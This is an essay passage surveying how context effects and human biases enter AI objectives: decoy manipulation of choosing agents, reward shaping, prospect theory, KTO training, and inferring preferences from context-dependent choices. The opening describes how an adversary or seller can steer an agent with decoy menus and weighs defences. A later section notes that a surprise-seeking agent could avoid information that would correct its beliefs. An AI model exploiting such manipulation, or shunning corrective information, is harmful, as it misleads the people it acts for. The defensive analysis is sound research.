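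The study shows that an adversary can exploit how a chooser learns without lying or making one option better than another. The adversary needs only a record of past choices and control over what comes next. Neither task involved decoys, so the study does not measure how much a menu can influence choices.

An agent that compares options can be manipulated in the same way. In the example with a reading error of 5, suppose the target is worth 20 and the competitor 23. Without a decoy, the agent chooses the competitor about 66% of the time. If a seller adds a slightly worse copy of the target, and the agent assumes that all three options came independently from the same source, it chooses the competitor only about 42% of the time. An agent that only read the values would choose better.

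The defence is to correct the agent's beliefs about menus. Suppose it knows that half of all third options are worse copies of the target and the rest are independent. A copy always loses to the target, whereas an independent option loses only half the time, so when the target beats the third option, the probability that it is a copy is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

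Beating a copy is no evidence of the target's value, so an agent without any readings should raise its estimate of the target by only a third of the usual 2.8, or about 0.9. The agent can do this without a change to its objective. But an agent whose objective included a bonus for options that beat a decoy would keep choosing the target even if it knew exactly what the seller was doing.

This defence is only as good as the agent's knowledge of who wrote the menu. A seller can behave honestly until the agent trusts its menus and then start adding copies, and an adversary like the one Dezfouli and colleagues built could learn when to switch. When the stakes are high and whoever wrote the menu profits from the choice, a designer may do better to withhold the comparisons and accept less accurate estimates.

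### Machines with little noise

The argument also has little practical use if capable machines are rarely uncertain enough to benefit.

This objection is mostly right about errors in calculation, and the argument already allows for it. If the second step fails, the third does not follow, and the designer has no reason to supply comparisons because they would only give the agent more to learn.

But faster calculation doesn't remove every kind of uncertainty. The diner who sees frog legs on the menu doesn't know who is in the kitchen, and thinking longer about the price of the steak wouldn't help him find out. A machine in his place would lack the same information, however powerful its processor, and would gain as much from reading the whole menu. Some problems are also too large for exact calculation even when every fact is available. A chess program has the rules and the exact position, but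 it still has to estimate the value of most moves.

The objection therefore applies more to the fourth step's recommendation to give a machine special actions for comparing two numbers, since these are worthwhile only if the machine's own estimates are poor. The other recommendation, to include the menu or the wording in the machine's observations, is worthwhile whenever the author of the menu has information that the machine lacks.

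### Values that depend on the menu

Some context effects would rightly persist no matter how much information improved. The economist Amartya Sen described one in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the bowl, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one.

Formally, this looks the same as the example of the apple and the cakes. Adding a second apple, which the guest doesn't choose, moves her from taking nothing to taking the first apple. She is not confused about the quality of the apples, and she would behave the same way if she knew everything about them. The choices of an agent trained to choose on her behalf should also depend on which options are on the menu, and would still do so after retraining with exact values. The test would correctly identify the effect as part of the objective, but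 a designer could not use it to decide whether the effect ought to be there.

Sen gives another example in which the menu only provides information. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer changes what the guest believes about the host. It would make no difference to a guest who already knew the host well, so this effect belongs in the policy, like the diner's switch to steak.

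One reply to the apple example is to describe the outcome more fully. The number of apples in the bowl matters to the guest only because she wants to leave something for the others. If the objective gives "eats an apple and leaves none" a lower score than "eats an apple and leaves one", the same scores can apply to every menu, and the first step of the argument holds again. The agent will also behave better in cases that a rule about counting apples would get wrong, such as when everybody else has gone home and it can take the last one.

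A drawback of this reply is that a determined designer could use it to defend any bias. "Eats a cake that was next to a sweeter cake" also describes an outcome, and an objective that gives it a high score reproduces the attraction effect perfectly. A reasonable standard for deciding which descriptions count is whether the person would still care about the difference after seeing exactly what it consisted of. The guest can explain why taking the last apple matters, but most people who switched to the ordinary cake for their health would probably not say that it had become healthier.

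In other cases, the dependence on the menu is harder to remove by redescribing the options. Sen also contrasts a person who fasts with one who starves because there is no food. Neither eats, but only the person fasting had the option to eat. An objective that captures this difference has to refer to the menu. The first step of the argument is therefore too strict as a general rule. A designer can keep decoys and wording out of the objective while including menu features that the person values for their own sake.

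### Preferences that people construct as they choose

Sen's guest has settled values, and the menu only affects how they apply. A more radical objection is that there may be no settled ranking of outcomes for the objective to represent. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values in each context, and that these values may have no common scale. The paper concludes that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected could agree on, rather than maximise anyone's preferences.

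Suppose someone is choosing between a well-paid job abroad and a modest one near their parents. Hearing of a third job, also near their parents but with a long commute, might make them think about how they want to spend their evenings and lead them to choose the modest job. The third job has worked as a decoy, but it may also have reminded them of something they value. If so, a designer who treated the shift as an error would discard the better-considered preference.

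This is a good reason to let context influence how an agent works out what a person values, but a weaker reason to reward the agent for following decoys. If the third job helped by reminding the person of their evenings, a question about their evenings should have helped too. If no reminder except the decoy has any effect, it is less plausible that the person was discovering a value.

The difficulty remains when someone has thought about everything relevant and still ranks neither option above the other. McKenzie and colleagues defend some framing effects on these grounds. But if an agent lets decoys break such ties, a series of individually harmless choices can add up to a loss. Suppose the agent's owner ranks neither a hat nor a scarf above the other, and would still rank neither higher if the hat had a small stain. A decoy beside the scarf leads the agent to exchange a clean hat for the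 scarf. A decoy beside a stained hat then leads it to exchange the scarf for the stained hat. Each exchange was permissible, but the owner now has a stained hat instead of a clean one, which the owner considers worse. The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse.

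## Human biases written into rewards and training losses

Several research groups have built a human bias into an agent's reward or training loss, although an agent can use the process behind a bias without being rewarded for the bias. Some did this to speed up learning, and others because the people the agent serves judge outcomes in a biased way. A trained agent can fail to act on the bias in its training signal, or act on one that nobody put there.

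### The optimal reward framework

A reward normally does two jobs. It defines what the designer wants, and it guides the agent while it learns. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated these jobs in what they called the optimal reward framework. The designer keeps one reward function, the objective reward, for scoring the agent's whole life, and gives the agent another, the subjective reward, to learn from. To find a good subjective reward, the designer tries many candidates, lets an agent learn from each, and keeps the one whose agent collects the most objective reward:

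$$f^{*} = \arg\max_{f}\; E\left[\sum_{t} r_t \;\middle|\; \text{the agent learns from } f\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the objective reward at step $t$. If the agent could find the best policy immediately, no other reward would work better than the objective reward. A different reward helps only because the agent has limits, such as poor exploration or little time to learn.

A designer can use the framework to measure whether a bias is worth rewarding. In the earlier example, the bonus for beating a decoy was not worth including because it made the agent choose worse options by the designer's own score, but rewarding another bias might be worthwhile.

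### Rewards for beating expectations and comparisons

People soon get used to a better life, and they compare what they have with what they hope for. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the framework to ask whether these habits could help a learner. Their agents used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and corrects it after each step. The subjective reward had three parts:

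$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,\bigl(r - Q(s,a)\bigr) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

The first part is the objective reward. The second is that reward minus what the agent expected, and the third is that reward minus an aspiration level $\rho$ that the designer sets. Dubey and colleagues searched over the weights on the three parts, the aspiration level and the learning settings, then compared the best agent of each type.

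In the main tests, the agent moved around a grid of 49 squares with walls, traps and one square of food, which gave an objective reward of 1 per step. The table shows the average total objective reward.

| Task | Plain reward | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after reaching the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
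| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. An agent with the plain reward gets 0 on every empty square, so before it finds the food it has no reason to prefer a new square to one it has visited. With an aspiration level of 0.9, each empty square gives −0.9, so the agent moves on to squares it has not tried. When the food moves, the plain agent's estimate for the old location is so high that it stays there for a long time. The comparing agent leaves sooner because its estimate is lower and it is penalized for every step without food.

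These gains are over a weak opponent. The plain agent explored only by making an occasional random move. Dubey and colleagues also tested their agents on ten slot machines with different average payouts, and there they included a standard algorithm that deliberately tries machines it is unsure about. It earned 4,876, compared with 4,384 for the plain agent, 4,649 for an agent with a fixed aspiration level and 4,796 for one whose aspiration level rose on a schedule. The designer could therefore have got more by improving the exploration and leaving the reward alone. (The standard algorithm did worse than the comparing agents after the payouts were reshuffled halfway through, a change it was not built for.)

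The aspiration level also needs tuning. The best value for the comparison-only agent was 0.9 when it could stay with the food, 0.05 when it had to find its way back each time, and 0.001 on a larger grid of 169 squares. Even with the best fixed value, it sometimes learned to avoid the food on the larger grid. In a simplified version, reaching the food sent the agent back to the start, where its estimates were very low, and it learned to take three steps to the food from the adjacent square instead of one. Adding the expectation term or lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through improved the agent's score.

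When the ten slot machines paid nearly the same, comparison gave no benefit: the comparing agents scored 4,786, and agents with the plain reward scored 4,792. The comparing agents still received much lower subjective rewards. Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a rough stand-in for happiness, and on that reading comparison made the agents dissatisfied without improving their results.

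### Which of these biases survive training

The comparison term looks like a change of goal, but in a task that never ends, a fixed aspiration level leaves the best policy unchanged. It takes the same amount from every step, whatever the agent does. In Q-learning with comparison only and $w_3 = 1$, the agent moves each estimate towards

$$r - \rho + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If we add $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ to every estimate, the aspiration level cancels and the rule is the one for the plain reward. A comparing agent whose estimates start at 0 therefore makes the same choices as a plain agent whose estimates start at $\rho/(1-\gamma)$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 90 for every action, so the plain agent would keep trying new actions because the ones it has tried turn out worse than 90. Dubey and colleagues report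 that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic starting estimates of this kind. By this algebra it can, for a fixed aspiration level, so their test presumably used other starting estimates.

In a task that can end, however, an agent that gets −0.9 on every ordinary step can gain by ending the task as soon as possible, even if there is food further on. Adding a comparison to such a task changes what the agent will do after training as well as how it learns.

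The expectation term changes the final policy in both kinds of task. Take $w_1 = 1$ and no comparison. Once the estimates have settled, they satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r + \frac{\gamma}{1+w_2}\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

for a predictable task, which is the usual equation with a lower discount factor. A weight of 0.1 on expectations turns a discount factor of 0.99 into 0.9. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. At 0.99 the later reward is worth 1.81 and the agent waits, but at 0.9 it is worth 0.70 and the agent takes the smaller one. The grids had only one kind of food, so their agents never had to make such a choice.

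### Values that people learn relative to a context

The agents on the grid compared every reward with the same aspiration level. People appear to use a different standard for each set of options, and this causes errors when they later see the options in new combinations.

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people learn about eight symbols that always appeared in the same four pairs. In one pair, the better symbol had a 75% chance of paying €1 and the worse one had a 25% chance. A second pair had the same probabilities but paid 10 cents. The other two pairs had losses in place of gains. Afterwards, participants chose between symbols in every possible pairing, without feedback.

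People chose the better 10-cent symbol, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of the choices that included it, but chose the worse €1 symbol, worth 25 cents on average, in only 41%. They also chose the better symbol from the 10-cent loss pair more often than the worse symbol from the 10-cent gain pair (56% against 42%), although the loss symbol lost money on average and the gain symbol made money. They showed the same reversals when choosing directly between the symbols.

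A later study provides a formula for this kind of learning. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, found that people's choices fit range normalization better than a rival rule that divides each reward by the sum of all the rewards on offer. Under range normalization, a learner stores a reward $R$ as its position between the lowest and highest rewards in its context:

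$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Suppose an agent learns about options worth 14 and 50 points in one context, and options worth 14, 60 and 86 points in another. The last column gives equal weight to each option's position in its own context and its position in the full range from 14 to 86.

| Option | Points | Position in its context | Half context, half full range |
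|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Middle of three | 60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Best of three | 86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the agent now has to choose between the options worth 50 and 60, it takes the 50 and loses 10 points. With full normalization, it cannot distinguish the 50 from the 86. Halving the influence of the context lets it distinguish them, but it still prefers the 50 to any middle option from the second context worth less than 68. In the experiment, two options worth 50 differed only in the alternatives shown with them, and people chose the one that had been the middle of three less often than the one that had been the best in its context. *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar preference between two options of equal value. About 65% of participants showed it on their first choice, but it was no longer significant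 over four repetitions.

Learning relative values helps people choose correctly when the stakes are small. If a person's choices follow the Luce model with values in units of 15 cents, the person chooses correctly 97% of the time when the options differ by 50 cents, but only 58% of the time when they differ by 5 cents. Rescaling the values makes the small-stakes pair as easy as the large-stakes one. In the 2018 experiment, people who relied more on relative values did better with the 10-cent pairs during learning but worse in the final test. Relative learning accounted for 42% of the differences between individuals in that test.

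A designer could get this benefit without the errors by having the agent store absolute values and rescale them only when making a choice. The available options would then be easy to tell apart, and their stored values would not depend on which other options they had appeared with. Bavard and colleagues tested a model of this kind as an account of people, and it failed because it does not reproduce people's errors. Their best model mixes absolute and relative rewards during learning, with about half the weight on each. Another explanation is that people add an internal reward to the money. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* finds nearly equal support for the two accounts in one data set, assigning 52% of participants to range adaptation and 45% to the internal reward. Under either account, the bias is in the signal people learn from, so it persists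 outside the context that produced it.

### The same errors without a relative reward

A language model can make these errors without being trained on relative rewards. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) gave five such tasks to four language models from 2023 and 2024. The prompt described slot machines and listed every past payout, so a model could find the best machine by averaging each machine's payouts. One version of the prompt also stated how the payouts in each round compared.

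Those comparisons raised the models' accuracy on the original sets of machines from 75% to 82% and lowered it on new combinations from 77% to 73%. In a small test with two pairs of machines, GPT-4 had to choose between one worth $18, which had been the better of its pair, and one worth $21, which had been the worse of its own. It chose the $21 machine in one of 57 runs.

The models had learned to predict text and then to follow instructions or hold a conversation. A fifth model, which had only learned to predict text, showed the bias too. With comparisons in the prompt, it chose the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time, when an ideal chooser would have done so 62.5% of the time. One cannot infer from such behaviour that the training objective contained a reward for relative success. An earlier study by the same group nearly eliminated the bias by instructing the models to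 estimate the average payouts before choosing, which would be surprising if the models were pursuing relative value for its own sake. (The models are old enough that the size of the effect says little about current ones.)

### Loss aversion and probability weighting

Economists have a more precise account of how people judge risky outcomes in prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992. People judge an outcome by its difference $d$ from a reference point, such as their current wealth:

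$$v(d) = d^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a gain}, \qquad v(d) = -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a loss}$$

The median estimates in 1992 were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before, for losses as well as gains. The factor $\lambda$ represents loss aversion. With these figures, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. If we leave aside how people weight probabilities, someone would accept a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if it could win them at least about $251.

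In prospect theory, people also give too much weight to rare events. In the 1992 version, a 1% chance of winning counts as about 5.5%. This version applies the weighting to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of getting at least $50, so economists call it cumulative prospect theory.

In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) had an agent maximise the value defined by cumulative prospect theory. They copied the human bias because the theory describes human decisions well, which makes it a natural candidate when people will judge the results. They were not trying to speed up learning. They applied the method to traffic light control.

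The objective is harder to maximise than an average. An agent can estimate an average one step at a time, but this objective weights each outcome by how likely better and worse outcomes are, so the agent has to estimate the whole distribution of total reward. The best policy may also have to choose between actions at random. Suppose an agent can take $50 for certain or a 1% chance of $1,000, and the objective uses the 1992 probability weights but counts each dollar equally.

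| Policy | Average winnings | Value under the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the $50 | $50 | 50.0 |
| Always gamble | $10 | 55.3 |
| Gamble 80% of the time | $18 | 59.6 |

Mixing helps because it makes the large prize even rarer, and the weights exaggerate the rarest outcomes most. But an agent that maximises this objective gives up $32 on average on its owner's behalf. Unlike the noisy agent that compares gambles, it would keep this bias even if it knew every probability exactly.

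Whether a human bias in the objective is a fault depends on what the system's owner wants. A driver who dreads a rare long delay may be worse off for worrying about it, in which case the traffic lights should take the dread into account. If the driver only misjudges how often such delays happen, lights that use the same wrong estimate will lengthen the average journey for no benefit. The driver's choices alone don't reveal which is true. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues work on the objective.

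### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

The best-known use of prospect theory in machine learning is in training language models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable.

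The loss compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it uses

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer that has become twice as probable has an $r_\theta$ of 0.69. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r_\theta$ over the answers that the model itself would give, a measure of how far it has moved from the reference model overall. The value of an example is

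$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and training minimises the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It replaces the powers in prospect theory's formula, which made training unstable, and $\beta$ sets how soon it flattens out.

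Making a good answer more probable raises its value only if $r_\theta$ rises by more than $z_0$. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, averaging their log ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero.

On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even when both used the same data, with each pair split into two separate answers for KTO. In a test, human judges preferred the KTO model's answer to a reference answer 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the DPO model.

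### What the ablations say about loss aversion

The default loss has no loss aversion, because it weights desirable and undesirable answers equally ($\lambda_D = \lambda_U = 1$). Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained models with variants of the loss, each with one feature changed. The table gives scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), for the same starting model and data.

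| Training loss | School mathematics | Difficult reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point ($z_0 = 0$) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Value curve that keeps getting steeper for losses, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line in place of the curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Undesirable answers count double ($\lambda_D = 0.5$) | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable answers count double ($\lambda_D = 2$) | 43.0 | 45.3 |

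The version closest to human loss aversion, in which undesirable answers count double, does worse than the default on both tests and very badly on the second. Removing the reference point lowers performance by about 4 points. The shape of the curve matters most, since replacing it with DPO's removes nearly all of KTO's advantage over DPO. These are single scores without error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the larger ones don't support the idea that loss aversion explains KTO's performance.

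KTO mainly takes diminishing sensitivity from prospect theory. Its S-curve is steepest at the reference point and nearly flat far from it, so examples far from that point have little influence on training. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose $r_\theta$ is 30 away from $z_0$ has less than a fifth of the influence of one at the reference point. A "desirable" answer to which the model assigns an extremely low probability may be mislabeled, and it has little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the same may happen to answers that are correct but hard to learn. An engineer could have chosen this curve to limit the effect of bad labels, without drawing on prospect theory.

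True loss aversion would also change which answers training makes more probable. Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters mark an answer as desirable and the rest mark it as undesirable. Training makes the answer more probable if $p\lambda_D > (1-p)\lambda_U$. A bare majority is enough when the weights are equal, but if undesirable labels counted 2.25 times as much, more than 69% of raters would have to approve. That could be sensible for a model that must avoid toxic language, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting undesirable answers more heavily for such tasks. For most other uses, they recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

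They also claim, more broadly, that DPO and a common reinforcement learning loss succeed partly because these losses also reflect human biases. They call such losses "human-aware", but their definition requires only a reference point and a value that never falls as the reward rises, so a loss can qualify without loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. They also concede that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

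These experiments also do not show that KTO produces a loss-averse model. KTO's training loss determines how strongly each labelled answer changes the model, and the tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Testing whether the model itself avoids losses would require offering it gambles.

KTO has stayed in use for practical reasons. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applied the idea to image generators. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factually accurate, and it cites two advantages of the method: each example needs only a single label, and the numbers of good and bad examples can be unequal. Neither advantage depends on people being averse to losses.

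### Goals that depend on the agent's expectations

All the designs so far start from a task someone has set. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own goals, as children do when they play. He proposes that the agent should choose the goal from which it expects the most positive surprise.

For each possible goal $g$, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. Let $V_g$ be the discounted reward that the agent's policy will really bring and $\hat V_g$ the agent's estimate of it. At each step, the prediction error is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current one:

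$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

When these errors are added up with discounting, each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the rewards and the first estimate, so the expected total is

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

Take a maze with a discount factor of 0.9, where an attempt ends when the agent reaches its goal.

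| Goal | True value | Agent's estimate | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A square one step away, fully learned | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| An exit ten steps away, underestimated | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The same exit, fully learned | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| A locked room that the agent thinks it can enter | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Gershman's agent picks the distant exit, whereas an agent that picked the goal with the highest value would always go to the nearby square. Once Gershman's agent has learned what the exit is worth, it stops going there. Gershman connects this with how people get used to good fortune and prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower.

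Within a single goal, the expectations do not change which policy is best. The estimate for the starting point is a fixed number, so the policy with the highest $U_g$ also has the highest $V_g$. The expectation term that Dubey and colleagues used, however, omits the estimate for the next state, so the intermediate estimates do not cancel and the agent becomes short-sighted. In Gershman's proposal, the bias affects only the agent's choice of goals, where it is intentional.

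Gershman argues that an agent that chooses its own rewards would gain nothing by declaring every state rewarding, because it would soon expect those rewards and the surprise would vanish. He also argues that learning slowly to keep its estimates low would reduce the rewards it actually gets. The second argument is weaker for an agent that maximizes only surprise, since a low estimate raises $U_g$ directly. He also considers a mixture of value and surprise, in which a valuable goal remains somewhat attractive after the agent has learned it.

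A harder problem is that the agent doesn't know $V_g$. If it used its own estimate, the expected surprise would be zero for every goal, so it needs a separate way to predict where its estimates are too low. Gershman says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. There are no simulations to compare with those on the grid. There is also no objective reward for scoring the agent, so a designer would have to judge it in other ways, such as by how many goals it learns to reach.

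The same formula predicts a human bias that few designers would want. When an agent overestimates its prospects, its expected surprise is negative, so it does better by avoiding information that would correct the estimate. Gershman compares this with people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. A robot that wrongly believed it could open the locked room would have a reason to avoid the door.

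## Inferring what a person wants from choices that depend on context

A context effect can end up in a machine's objective without anyone deciding to put it there. Suppose a system has to learn how much a person values two products. When a shop offers only these two, the person picks each of them half the time. When the shop adds a decoy, the person picks the target 55% of the time, the competitor 40% and the decoy 5%. If the system sees only the larger menu and assumes the Luce model, it infers a difference in value of

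$$v(\text{target}) - v(\text{competitor}) = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.40} \approx 0.32$$

The person has no such preference. More data from the same menu won't help, because it only increases the system's confidence in its estimate of 0.32. If the data come equally from both menus, the system's estimate of the gap settles at about 0.15, which is wrong for both.

An error of this size can reverse the inferred preference. If the competitor is better by 0.2 and the decoy shifts the odds as before, the system infers that the target is better by 0.12. The person would still buy the competitor fairly often, but a machine that shops for them and maximises the inferred value will buy the target every time. A seller could cause this just by keeping the decoy on display while the system is learning.

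This kind of inference still usually starts from the Luce model. *From Weights to Words* (2026) begins with the model's two-option version and describes it as the standard model behind training language models on human feedback, where context effects cause their own problems.

### Reward-rational choice

Much of what people do around a robot doesn't look like a choice from a menu. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a robot can treat it as one anyway. The designer specifies a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person could have picked, and a grounding function $\psi$ that turns each option into robot behaviour, so that a reward $r$ can score it. The person then picks option $c$ with probability

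$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

In the Luce model with a rationality parameter $\beta$, a person picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and picks the best option more often as $\beta$ grows.

| What the person does | Options they could have picked | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two robot movements | The two movements | The movement itself |
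| Demonstrates a task | Every movement they could have demonstrated | The movement itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or finishing the plan |
| Gives an instruction | Everything they could have said | Any movement that fits the words |

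In the off-switch example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its plan being worth 2 more or 2 less than stopping, and $\beta$ is 1. A person would switch the robot off 88% of the time if the plan were worse than stopping and 12% of the time if it were better. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot should therefore raise its probability that the plan is worse to 88%, and it can avoid similar plans in future.

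The formula is convenient because a robot can combine all these kinds of evidence in one calculation. But the denominator includes every option in $\mathcal{C}$, and for most kinds of feedback the robot never observes that set. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may assume the wrong set. Even with the correct set, a robot that uses the formula will misinterpret choices influenced by a decoy.

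### Assuming the wrong menu

A robot watches someone buy peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one that contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. Since they didn't choose between the two packets, the purchase is not evidence of what they like. If the robot assumes they saw both, it will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

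The example comes from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), which simulated many such mistakes. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a 20-by-20 grid with patches of lava. The person picked the best route from their own menu, and the robot inferred the reward from that route while assuming a different menu. The paper measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the right menu, across 24 cases of each kind of mistake.

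| Robot's assumed menu | Best route of all is on | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's routes | Both menus | 0.04 |
| Adds routes the person did not have | Both menus | −0.04 |
| Does both | Both menus | −0.001 |
| Adds routes the person did not have | The robot's menu only | 0.23 |
| Does both | The robot's menu only | 2.06 |

In every row the median loss was zero, so most mistakes did no harm. A few were very harmful, and the largest loss in the bottom row was 24.7. These harmful mistakes happen when the person's choice is the worst item on the robot's list. In one case, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when they actually wanted a short route with as little lava as possible.

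The first two rows mirror each other. If the person would pick the same route from either menu, swapping the menus turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is then zero, provided each pair of menus is equally likely to occur either way round.

They suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large menu, since this makes the harmless mistakes more likely and the worst ones less likely. The advice would not have helped the robot in the shop, whose list was already too long. When a robot's list includes everything on the person's menu, it normally also includes something worse than what the person chose, which limits the damage. The shopper saw only one packet, so this protection was missing.

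Most of these menus were random, but one experiment based the simulated person's menu on a plausible human habit. The grid had a square called the goal, and the person considered only routes that ended there, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The robot's menu also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot interpreted the person's choice of a lava-crossing route as a rejection of the lava-free one, and lost 0.67 as a result. A designer could easily make this mistake without noticing, because both menus look reasonable.

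### Counting near-duplicates as separate options

A robot that knows exactly which options a person has can still misjudge what the person wants if it treats similar options as unrelated, as the Luce model does with the red and blue buses. This problem is hard for a robot to avoid because any arm movement has countless slight variations.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each option's weight by the number of options that resemble it:

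$$P(i) \propto \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ measures how similar options $i$ and $j$ are, from 0 for unrelated options to 1 for identical ones. Each option has a similarity of 1 to itself, so three identical routes each get a third of the weight one would get alone.

In an online test of this, people chose routes around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 people saw one good route on the left and three on the right, and 41% of them went left. This result ruled out the Luce model's prediction of 23% but was consistent with the new model's prediction of 47.5%. With so few people, it would also have been consistent with many other predictions between 30% and 50%.

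Because of this error, a system that applied the Luce model to the second group would infer that people value the left route about 0.73 more than each right one, although the first group slightly preferred the right. That is more than twice the false gap in the decoy example.

In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that a robot inferred the reward more accurately when its model matched the way the simulated person chose. Their new model, which assumes that people group similar options, did worse than the older one when the simulated person didn't group them, so it helps only to the extent that real people do. They also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task to keep it away from a laptop. A robot cannot list every movement the arm could have made, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. For the laptop task, inferences from a single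 demonstration varied less from sample to sample with the new model, as long as the samples were small. When the robot pooled all 12 demonstrations, the new model's inferences varied more. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so the experiment measured only how consistent the inferences were.

Correcting for similarity makes the decoy problem worse. A decoy resembles the target, so the new model predicts that it will take choices from the target. Suppose the model treats the decoy as half a copy of the target and unrelated to the competitor. If the target gets 55% of choices and the competitor gets 40%, the model estimates that the target is better by 0.72 instead of 0.32, because the target did so well despite competing with a similar option. A designer therefore needs to know which context effect is present before correcting for one.

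### Biases that reveal what a person wants

In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in simulations that an irrational person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism and random error, by changing one part of the calculation that a perfect planner would make. A robot that knew the kind and degree of irrationality then tried to infer each simulated person's reward from their behaviour. For seven of the eight kinds, the robot inferred the reward better when the person had some degree of irrationality than when they had none. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory.

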